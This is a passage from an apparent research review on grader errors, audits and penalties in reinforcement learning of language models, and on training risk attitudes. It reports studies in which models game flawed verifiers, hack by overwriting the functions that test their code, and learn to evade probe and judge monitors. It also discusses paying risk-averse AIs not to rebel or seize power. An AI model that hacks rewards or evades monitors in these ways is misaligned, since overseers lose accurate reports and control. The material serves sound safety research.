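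Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to the answers containing a trigger. In their tests, common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training. The initial false-positive rate predicted the damage poorly. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides, although it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start.

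Systematic false negatives did less harm, because the models learned to avoid them. One verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a delay.

The researchers also used a perfect verifier on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse took one step in two. In most cases, the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything and gave no learning signal, so almost all the useful learning came from the perfect one.

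With real verifiers, the effect of a flaw depends largely on whether the model happens to find it. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve answers with generic openings. After training against it, 94% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". Against another judge, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But a set of incomplete software tests inflated the training reward without reducing accuracy on new problems, and its false positives didn't increase over 800 steps.

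### Repeating a check until it passes

Random errors become worth pursuing when a model may try again. If a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.05, independently each time, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 tries is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a pass earns 1 and a failure carries no penalty, a model can therefore get an expected reward of 0.64 from an answer it has already identified as wrong. This is variance exploitation, like best-of-n selection, except that the variation comes from the grader. A penalty of more than 0.05 per try would remove the gain, but it would also discourage honest attempts at very hard problems.

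Developers can set this up by accident. Software teams often rerun a test that sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if a team reruns such a test until it passes and doesn't record the attempts, too many of the accepted programs will have passed by luck. It treats a rerun as legitimate only if the records show that the environment changed while the code and the test stayed the same.

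The 64% figure assumes that a verifier's errors are independent, but real verifiers' errors often aren't. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of the wrong answers to the 500 mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. If a verifier always gives the same answer the same grade, resubmitting that answer gains nothing, and the model has to write different wrong answers instead.

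For that case, Iyengar gives an exact formula. Let a be the chance that a new answer is right and accepted, and let s be the chance that the verifier accepts it at all. If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, the chance that it submits a right one after N tries is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Suppose the model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and the verifier has a false-positive rate of 5% and no false negatives. Then the verifier accepts a right answer on 1% of tries (a = 0.01) and an answer of either kind, right or wrong, on 5.95% (s = 0.0595). Within 20 tries, the system submits an answer 71% of the time but a right answer only 12% of the time. Even with unlimited tries, the chance of submitting a right answer can't exceed a/s, or 17%.

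More attempts at a problem can make the results worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) simulated repeated attempts at coding problems and applied a penalty for each false positive, a wrong program that passed the tests. The benefit soon levelled off and then turned negative, because easy problems needed only a few attempts and later attempts mostly went to hard problems, where false positives were more likely.

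### Rare but enormous errors

A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 can never be wrong by more than 1. Reward models can give much higher scores, and a few huge errors may then matter more than all the small ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied whether a penalty on KL divergence protects against this. The penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, but it may fail if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

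For example, suppose the original model writes an output with an error above t with probability 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. A trained model that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 in average reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If it instead produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs, it again gains at least 10, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.001. Its other outputs needn't be any better than before. If the original model's probability of an error above t were e^(−t), the KL divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

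Such a policy almost always gets ordinary scores but on rare occasions gets a very high one. Training would favour it for its average reward, which doesn't require a preference for risk. But the grader has to inflate the same output's score every time. If the error varied randomly with each grading, no output would be worth seeking out for its error.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. They tested two reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring nonsense, but the sequences they found were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by about 13 and the average reward by only about 0.02. They warn that future reward models could be different, and note that a bounded reward prevents the problem.

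*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence. The order-2 version averages the ratio of new to old probabilities before taking the logarithm, so it penalises a model heavily for producing outputs that used to be almost impossible. In the example above, this divergence is about 4.6 for both policies instead of shrinking towards 0. The paper's guarantees cover somewhat lighter tails than the one in this example. In its experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties limited extreme scores better than KL penalties, both with artificial heavy-tailed rewards and when the researchers searched for text that would fool the reward model.

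### Guessing as a gamble on the grader

A model can also gamble when the grader makes no mistakes, because the model may not know whether its answer is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". An answer with a chance c of being right scores c on average, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that such tests help explain why models state falsehoods confidently.

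This kind of guessing isn't a sign of risk-seeking. A guess can't earn less than an abstention, so a risk-averse model would guess too.

The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. With a penalty of L, an answer given with confidence c scores c − (1 − c)L on average, which beats abstaining when c is above L/(1 + L). A confidence threshold of t therefore requires a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is 1 for 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in each question, so that a single model can do well at every threshold.

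Much larger penalties are necessary if the developer checks only a share p of the answers and accepts the rest. An answer then earns 1 when unchecked, so its average is

(1 − p) + p × (c − (1 − c)L)

Setting this to 0 gives

L = 1/(p(1 − c)) − 1

For a threshold of 75% with 10% of answers checked, the penalty has to be 1/(0.1 × 0.25) − 1 = 39. At that confidence, a quarter of the answers are wrong and the developer catches a tenth of those, or one answer in 40. The other 39 earn 1 each, which offsets the one penalty of 39. If the penalty stayed at 3, even an answer that was certainly wrong would earn an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should never abstain.

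| Confidence threshold | Penalty, all answers checked | Penalty, 10% checked | Penalty, 2% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 19 | 99 |
| 75% | 3 | 39 | 199 |
| 90% | 9 | 99 | 499 |

These penalties are for risk-neutral models. The exponential utility function from earlier gives the thresholds for models with mild risk attitudes.

| Model | Threshold, all checked, penalty 3 | Threshold, 10% checked, penalty 39 |
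|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (α = 0.1) | 79% | 98% |
| Risk-neutral | 75% | 75% |
| Risk-seeking (α = −0.1) | 71% | 3% |

When every answer is checked, the three models behave almost alike. When checks are rare and the penalty is large, the risk-averse model hardly ever answers and the risk-seeking one almost always does. A difference in risk attitude that is too small to notice in ordinary training could therefore have a large effect under these conditions.

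The rare penalty is also harder to learn. A model that answers at exactly 75% confidence has a 36% chance of giving 40 answers without a penalty. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would further weaken the penalty's effect on learning, as it does with rare fines.

The developer can avoid this by scoring unchecked answers 0, the same as an abstention. A penalty of 3 then sets a risk-neutral model's threshold at 75% for any p, because only checked answers affect the average.

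Random grading errors also shift the confidence threshold for answering. The baseline cancels the effect of false positives only when they raise the expected reward of every option equally, and they don't raise the reward for abstaining. For example, if a verifier accepts every right answer and a third of wrong ones, and rejected answers get a penalty of 3, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining above 62.5% confidence instead of above 75%.

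### Rewards for honest confidence

Instead of choosing a threshold, a developer can have the model state its confidence and reward it for accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked a model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and used the reward

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a chance c of being right, the average reward is highest when q = c, and it then equals c². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. For instance, with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.2.

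If the developer used a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one, the model could gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions, after removing information needed to answer some of them. They compared this reward with ordinary right-or-wrong training. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

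| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind of question | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding honest confidence barely reduced accuracy. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward itself, since asking the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. But on unfamiliar questions, the model trained with this reward still had a large calibration error of 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

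This reward also depends on the grader. If the grader makes random errors, the model earns the most reward by stating a confidence of FP + Jc, which is the chance that the grader will accept the answer rather than the chance that it is right. If the developer checked 10% of answers and counted the rest as correct, a model that was right half the time would do best to claim 95% confidence. The developer could avoid this distortion by choosing which answers to check at random and leaving the rest out of training.

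## Do frequent mild checks train better behaviour than rare severe ones?

Wang and colleagues compared random audits with the same average fine and found that frequent mild ones trained a slightly better language model than rare severe ones. This doesn't show that the model was risk-seeking, because the rare audits also produced noisier updates and discouraged inflated scores less on average.

### The audit experiment

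The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to answer general requests. The proxy score came from a reward model built on the same base model, and two larger reward models supplied the more trustworthy "gold" score for the audits. The researchers put both scores on a common scale and measured each answer's inflation, meaning how far its proxy score exceeded its gold score. Each answer earned its proxy score unless an audit replaced it with

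gold score − F × (inflation above a tolerance)

They set the tolerance at a level that about 10% of answers exceeded before reinforcement learning. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 and an answer has a proxy score of 2 and a gold score of 1. It earns 2 if it isn't audited. If audited, it earns −24 with F = 50 and −1.5 with F = 5.

The main comparison used audit probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2, with F chosen so that the average fine, pF, was always 1. The researchers picked this value after short pilot runs, in which average fines of 0.1 and 0.3 had little effect. Each setting had three runs with different random seeds, and each run had 600 steps of 512 answers.

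The audited models had trained partly on the gold score, so it was no longer a neutral measure of quality. Two Gemma 4 models therefore judged each final model's answers to 300 prompts against answers from before reinforcement learning. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judges preferred the final model. The capture index is the share of the gain in proxy score not matched by a gain in gold score. It is 0 if the whole gain was real, 1 if none of it was, and negative if the gold score rose by more than the proxy score.

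| Training | Fine F | Win rate | Gold score | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 0.666 | 1.67 | 0.41 |
| Random audits, p = 0.02 | 50 | 0.672 | 1.72 | 0.20 |
| Random audits, p = 0.05 | 20 | 0.709 | 1.71 | 0.21 |
| Random audits, p = 0.2 | 5 | 0.714 | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| Random audits, p = 0.05, no fine | 0 | 0.680 | 1.73 | 0.37 |
| Gold score for every answer | 0 | 0.757 | 2.24 | −0.26 |

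The win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in p, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. The researchers had chosen this test in advance, and the slope was nearly the same for each judge alone. The model with frequent audits won about 13 more of the 300 comparisons than the one with rare audits. Most of that gain came between 2% and 5%, but the runs at 5% varied a lot, so the shape of the trend is uncertain.

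Rare severe audits halved the capture index, mainly because the proxy score rose roughly a quarter less. The win rate barely improved and the gold score hardly changed, so the model inflated its score less without giving much better answers.

Wang and colleagues also asked models about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Models trained on this proxy without audits invented details in 97% of cases, up from 83% before reinforcement learning. The researchers didn't report this test for the audited models, so it is unclear whether audits made them more truthful.

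### Equal fines, unequal incentives

Keeping pF at 1 equalized the average fine but not the average incentive. Unlike in the audit example, an audit here also replaces the inflated score, and frequent audits do this ten times as often as rare ones. Above the tolerance, an extra point of inflation adds 1 to the reward of an unaudited answer and subtracts F from that of an audited one. On average, it changes the reward by

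(1 − p) × 1 − p × F = −p

which is −0.02 under the rare audits and −0.2 under the frequent ones. In the example with a tolerance of 0.5, the inflated answer earns 1.48 on average under the rare audits. An equally good answer with inflation exactly at the tolerance earns 1.49, so the extra inflation costs almost nothing. Under the frequent audits, the two answers earn 1.30 and 1.40.

Frequent audits therefore give a risk-neutral model a stronger incentive to avoid excess inflation, which could explain some or all of the difference in win rates. A cleaner experiment would subtract only the fine from an audited answer's proxy score, so that the average reward for a given answer would be the same at every p.

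### Noise, correct reward or a taste for risk?

Frequent audits also give the model more correct reward to learn from, which might explain their advantage. Wang and colleagues tested this at one audit rate, 5%. Audits without a fine improved the win rate by 0.014 over no audits, while audits with a fine improved it by 0.043, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on the fine. Wang and colleagues conclude that deterrence mattered more than the extra gold reward. But they did not run audits without a fine at p = 0.2, where audits supply four times as much gold reward, so the extra reward could still explain part of the advantage of frequent audits.

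The researchers attribute part of the effect to noise. Their training method compares each answer's reward with the average for the other seven answers to the same prompt. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide the result by the standard deviation, so large fines keep their full size. The lowest advantage was −28.7 at p = 0.02, −7.5 at p = 0.2 and −1.3 without audits. If one answer has an advantage of −28.7 and the other seven have equal rewards, each of those seven gets an advantage of +4.1, even if some are inflated answers that escaped an audit.

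These effects cancel out on average, but rare audits produce few fines to average over. Early in training, there would be about one fine per step at p = 0.02, and about a third of the steps would have none. At p = 0.2, there would be about ten fines per step.

No condition in the experiment isolates this noise. Researchers could isolate it by giving every answer the average penalty for its inflation, instead of auditing at random. This would require a gold score for every answer, which sampling is meant to avoid, but it would be feasible in a small experiment. If the model then did better at the settings for p = 0.02, that would mean noise was part of the problem.

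The experiment didn't measure the model's risk attitude, for example by having it choose between gambles with equal averages and different spreads. A risk-seeking model would respond less to rare severe fines, but so would a risk-neutral one that faces weaker average incentives and noisier updates. The audits also covered only one small model with one proxy. The experiment is decent evidence that frequent mild audits work better in this setting, but it doesn't show why.

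### Random and targeted audits

Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only suspicious answers. They scored each answer with a second proxy, built on a different base model, and audited the answer if the first proxy's score was higher by more than a set threshold. They chose the threshold so that 5% of answers would be audited, but the two proxies disagreed more as training went on, and the audit rate averaged 8.2%. The win rate was 0.731, compared with 0.709 for random audits with probability p = 0.05, though the difference could be due to chance.

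Compared with no audits, the win rate rose by 0.0026 per thousand targeted audits and by 0.0028 per thousand random audits at p = 0.05. The other random schedules gained much less per thousand audits, about 0.0010 at p = 0.02 and 0.0008 at p = 0.2. More frequent audits gave a better model, but a developer paying for each audit would have got the best value at an audit rate of about 5%.

A fixed threshold also gives the model something to avoid. There were 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict, against 0.1% more under random audits, which have no threshold. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so this is only a weak sign of avoidance. The overall audit rate rose, so if the model did learn to stay below the threshold, it didn't do so on a large scale.

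### When the auditor also learns

In those experiments, the designers fixed the audit rule in advance. Agarwal and colleagues trained the auditor as well, so its rate of checking could change. Their solver and auditor both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. A separate set of tests determined whether the program was correct.

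With one fixed set of rewards, the auditor almost stopped checking as the solver wrote more correct programs, which the inspection game would suggest. Just over halfway through training, the auditor did not test 99.7% of programs. At the end, 59.8% of the solver's outputs were still wrong programs.

In the adaptive version, a controller chose between eight sets of rewards. After each round of training, it measured results on separate problems and favoured sets that had recently worked well. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of outputs, which is 52% below the best comparison run. On another benchmark, the share was 57%, compared with 84% for a version with fixed right-or-wrong rewards.

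The adaptive solver achieved this partly by abstaining more, and it solved fewer of that benchmark's problems overall than the version with fixed rewards. But it mostly abstained on problems it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer every problem in their main test set, 86% of its answers to the problems it would have skipped failed, compared with 58% of its answers overall.

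This experiment provides little evidence on whether penalties should be mild or severe. One set of rewards penalised a caught bug by 0.4 and another by 1.8, but the controller ended up valuing the two sets almost equally, at 0.278 and 0.263. The sets also differed in the reward for an uncaught bug, and each version had only one training run.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a solver alone, with a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for abstaining. After training, it abstained on 97.5% of problems and solved only 1.5%. The reward for abstaining seems to have caused this, because a solver trained alone without it kept answering, and 62% of its outputs were wrong.

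The collapse looks like extreme risk aversion. To maximize its average reward, the solver should have abstained only when its chance of being right was below 10%. It earned about 0.11 per problem, while the adaptive solver got 42% right when forced to answer every problem.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be another explanation, but the researchers didn't test it. If seven of eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and one is an abstention, the abstention's reward is only 0.1 higher than the others. The division turns this into an advantage of +2.65, the same as for a single correct program among seven wrong ones. Training could therefore push as strongly towards abstaining on hard problems as towards solving them, and the habit could spread to easier problems.

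### Penalties from imperfect monitors

Other experiments penalized cheating whenever an imperfect monitor detected it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the function that tested its code. A successful hack earned a reward of 3.5, the same as a correct program. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in all ten runs. In an earlier version of the experiment, described in *Steering RL Training*, it learned to hack in only about 80 to 100 steps.

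Wong and colleagues then added monitors that subtracted 3 from the reward of any answer they flagged. One simulated monitor made random errors 10% of the time. With this monitor, a hack earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt, which succeeded about 35% of the time, earned about 1.25 after false alarms. They report that the results with simulated monitors were consistent with this kind of comparison between average rewards.

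The same arithmetic may explain why the real monitors often failed. Some were probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and others were language models acting as judges. The table uses the monitors' error rates from before training and an assumed 35% success rate for honest attempts.

| Monitor | Hacks caught | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
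|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 3.11 | 1.53 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Probe, loose threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Language-model judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

Hacking earned at least as much reward as honest work under every real monitor in the table, so a risk-neutral model would have had reason to hack. The models also learned to evade the real monitors during training, which increased the reward from hacking further.

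Wong and colleagues also varied the size of the penalty and how readily the monitor applied it. Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking. Heavier ones worked better, but they could also make the model collapse into useless answers. This happened in 40% of runs in one setting, where the penalty grew with the monitor's suspicion score, up to twice the reward for correctness. Nearly every answer lost some reward there, so the model could gain by writing something trivial that the monitor didn't penalize.

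None of these comparisons kept the average penalty fixed, so they can't separate the effect of frequency from that of severity. They do suggest that a very large penalty can do harm even when checks are frequent.

Catching hacks without penalizing them didn't reliably prevent hacking either. In one condition, a perfect monitor removed every successful hack from training, but four of ten runs still learned to hack. The training data still included failed hacks and correct programs that unnecessarily overwrote the tests, so training could reinforce the habit. Making honest work more rewarding by using easier problems helped, with only 60% of unmonitored runs learning to hack.

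Penalties can reduce cheating when they are large enough and the monitor is accurate. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents based on Qwen3-8B with a monitor that also reads the model's internal activity. Strong penalties reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the agents still produced honest, correct solutions. Weak penalties can fail even if the monitor catches every cheat. If the reward for passing the tests is 1 and the penalty is 0.5, an agent caught cheating still gets 0.5, which is more than the 0 it would get for failing honestly.

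### Rare audits as a backstop

Rare, intensive audits might still be useful as a backup for lighter checks. In one proposed system, which has no experimental data yet, a verifier inspects each finished task while the model separately reports anything improper it did. If they disagree, a stronger verifier investigates. If both report no problem, the system usually accepts the result but sends a small random share of these cases to the stronger verifier. Otherwise, the model could learn to exploit a flaw that the first verifier always misses and the model never reports.

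These audits would mainly serve to discover such flaws, which takes far fewer checks than deterrence does. Suppose the system accepts 10,000 results, 1% of them are undetected hacks, and the stronger verifier audits 2% at random. If it detects every hack it checks, those 200 audits have an 87% chance of finding at least one. The developer could then repair the first verifier so that it catches that kind of hack every time. But if only one of the 10,000 accepted results were a hack, the chance of finding it would be 2%.

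## Do trained risk attitudes carry over to new situations?

Rare checks might teach a language model to gamble on not being caught, and this habit would do more harm if it spread to the model's other decisions. In experiments that directly rewarded cautious or bold answers, models learned risk attitudes that partly carried over to unfamiliar formats and much larger stakes. There seems to be no published study of whether random checks produce an attitude that spreads.

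### Asking a model to choose

The usual way to measure a model's risk attitude is to offer it many pairs of gambles and fit a utility function to its choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this with twelve models. Each question described two investment portfolios by their average return and standard deviation, and the model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

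average return − β × average squared return

where a positive β means risk aversion. Suppose portfolio A returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10, and portfolio B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30. Their average squared returns are 125 and 1,044. Qwen3-8B had a β of about 0.003, so it would value A at 4.6 and B at 8.9 and choose B. Ministral 3 8B had a β of about 0.011, so it would value them at 3.6 and 0.5 and choose A. These two models were at the ends of the range, and all twelve were risk-averse.

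However, the order of the options also affected the choices. When one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, the seven models with public weights always chose it. When one had a higher return and the other had less risk, swapping their order changed which portfolio the models chose 14% of the time. This rose to 42% for pairs that the formula rated as equal. A weak risk attitude would show up mainly in such near-ties, so an experimenter has to show each pair in both orders and average the results.

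Wording can also affect whether a risk attitude carries over. When Buchanan and Foster put the portfolios in a compact table instead of full sentences, the β of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.009 to 0.0002, making the model almost risk-neutral. The β of Qwen3-8B hardly changed.

A fitted curve is also meaningless if it predicts the model's choices badly. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted many kinds of utility function to models' choices between lotteries and tested the best one on new lotteries. It predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions, but only 70% for the base model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 83% for the instruction-trained version and 75% for the base model. They were only 74% and 60% for the other two models, which the paper appears to class as trained on human feedback. Random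 guessing would give 50%. Yet all six models had "average" risk tolerance on a standard 13-question test for investors. A questionnaire can therefore give a model an ordinary score even if its choices don't follow any simple preference.

### What models say and what they choose

Prompts can change a model's questionnaire answers without changing its choices in the same way. In Wang, Li and Chen's tests, a bold prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's questionnaire score from 23 to 45, and a cautious one lowered it to 16. But putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt didn't make the models' lottery choices match a target utility function. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) found that telling GPT-4 to be risk-seeking or risk-averse didn't reliably change its behaviour.

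Even a model's questionnaire answers can be hard to reconcile with each other. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models were very unwilling to take recreational risks, such as extreme sports, but often rated those risks as less worrying than people do. Such caution may come from training to give safe advice rather than from an estimate of the odds.

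### One model, several attitudes

Repeated games show how a model reacts to its own wins and losses. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each and a slot machine that paid three times the bet with probability 0.3. Each dollar bet lost 10 cents on average, so a risk-neutral or risk-averse agent should have stopped at once. With bets fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, the rate ranged from 5% to 72%, depending on the model.

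Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest rate. Other researchers tested the same model in the experiments above, with very different results.

| Test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Result |
|---|---|
| Investor questionnaire | Average risk tolerance |
| Portfolios described in sentences | Second most risk-averse of twelve models |
| Portfolios in a compact table | Almost risk-neutral |
| Slot machine, $10 bets | Bankrupt in 0.4% of games |
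| Slot machine, free choice of bet | Bankrupt in 72% of games |

The bankruptcies may have causes other than a preference for risk. Half of the prompts left out the odds, so the model may have misjudged them. An explicit instruction to maximize expected value also narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting in every model that showed a gap, which suggests that the models often didn't calculate expected value unless told to. Most of the bankruptcies came from changing bets during play. Llama went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to pick one bet of up to $70 and keep it, but in 85% when it could pick a new bet each round under the same limit.

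Lee and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test, an investment game in which the most and least variable gambles had the same average loss. Models usually preferred the least variable one. When prompted to set their own profit goal, they chose the most variable gamble 38–42% of the time, up from 26–32%.

A goal can make large bets sensible even for an agent with no preference for risk. If all that matters is turning $100 into $300 on the slot machine, betting everything once works 30% of the time, while betting $10 at a time works about 8%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models with a goal openly raised their target during play in 25–37% of games.

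Risk attitudes seem more stable in poker. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play 30 sessions of 100 hands, each against copies of itself. GPT-5.4 chose to enter about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered about 18–23%. These differences mostly persisted when the six models played each other. When the researchers raised the compulsory bets, most models entered fewer hands, but Gemini-3.1-Pro hardly changed. Most models also became more cautious when they had fewer chips but their opponents did not.

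Entering many hands doesn't necessarily show a taste for risk, though, because entering and folding have different average payoffs. At the mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini won 8%. These percentages count hands rather than chips, but playing often may have been a good strategy against opponents who folded a lot.

### From lottery questions to other decisions

Fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, has worked better than prompting with examples. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a β of 0.0001 or 0.0045, and the β values estimated from its choices between new portfolios were 0.00009 and 0.0046. However, the new questions had the same format as the training questions.

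Wang, Li and Chen used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, to match models' choices between two lotteries to a target utility function. The trained models made the choice that fit this function 85–98% of the time on new pairs, and 71–94% of the time with four options, where guessing would give 25%.

Some of these models also answered a questionnaire about five areas of life. The model with the most risk-seeking target was the most willing to take financial risks, but its answers about ethics, health, recreation and social life changed less. It also rated risks as less serious than the other models did. Training on choices had therefore changed how dangerous the model said risks were as well as its willingness to take them, which makes it even harder to tell whether a model takes risks because it misjudges them or because it prefers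 them.

### The case for risk-averse AIs

A recent safety proposal depends heavily on how far trained risk attitudes carry over to new situations. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, argues that developers should try to make AI systems risk-averse about the money, computing power and other resources they control. If such a system turned out to have harmful goals, people could pay it to cooperate rather than try to seize power.

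Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability 0.5 and leave it with nothing otherwise. If it is risk-neutral, the only offer that beats rebelling is more than half of everything it could seize. Thornley and MacAskill compare this with an AI whose utility from wealth w, in dollars, is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This is the exponential utility function from the first section, with α = 0.01 and a constant added. It never exceeds 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5 however much the AI could seize. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise, an offer of $394 is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) ≈ 0.5001, slightly more than rebelling. At a 10% annual discount rate, $394 spread over time is about 10 cents a day.

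The deal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it put the chance of a successful rebellion at 60% and the chance of payment at 51%, no payment would be large enough. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might rebel for this reason, but expects weaker ones to come first and to be useful for safety research.

Too much caution would also be a problem. Suppose the AI could either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α = 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of 0.09, so the AI cooperates. With α = 0.1, stealing has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperating 0.51, so the AI steals. There is more room for error if the AI is less cautious than intended. An AI with α = 0.000001 would be almost risk-neutral about $1,000, but an offer of about $3.94 million would still prevent a rebellion.

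### Training on small gambles, testing on enormous ones

Developers can't safely let an AI practise choosing between cooperation and a real chance to take over. They would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution extends to much larger ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B. The training questions had prizes of up to $100, and the test prizes were up to 98 orders of magnitude bigger. The training target was the utility function above, with α = 0.01.

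Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in about 2% of the questions with the largest stakes. After supervised fine-tuning on worked answers, it did so in about 70%. The figure was 52% with DPO and 39% with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it answers. The researchers found similar effects in four other models. But the best versions of Qwen3-8B still chose the risky option about a third of the time, which is far too often for a safeguard against rebellion.

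A model might also pass such a test without having learned the utility function. One medium-stakes question offers an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 otherwise. The averages are $14,280 and $678,800. The target agent takes the first gamble because it loses less often, and so would a model that had only learned to choose the option more likely to win. (The target agent is in fact so cautious at these stakes that it would rather lose $69,800 for certain than take either gamble.)

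In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained risk attitudes carry over to questions in new formats. Some tests replaced the numerical odds with words such as "likely", while others asked the model to divide up a budget or act through a software tool. The researchers compared the earlier training methods with character training, in which one copy of the model has a written description of the kind of agent it should be in its prompt, and a second copy is trained to answer more like the first. The training situations were open-ended and didn't include pairs of options with numerical odds.

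All four models in the study behaved cautiously when the description was in the prompt, a better result for prompting than the 2024 one with GPT-4. Training the description into the models gave less consistent results. On the original benchmark, two Gemma models almost matched their prompted copies, while two Qwen models improved much less.

In the changed formats, however, the best Qwen versions made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the benchmark questions. Without a menu of options, the benchmark-trained models often answered in their old training format and put the whole budget on the gamble. But on the Gemma models, the benchmark training did as well or better. The researchers also picked the best Qwen versions from twelve, each with a different description, so luck may have raised the Qwen scores.

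In the Gemma models, caution about dollars carried over strongly to computing time, but only weakly to saving lives and to money for a user. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious. When two options were close in value for the target agent, it always chose the more cautious one.

As a side effect, character training made all four models more inclined to choose immediate rewards in a questionnaire. This could work against the proposal, because an AI that cares less about the future needs a higher daily wage to make cooperation worthwhile.

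### Objections and replies

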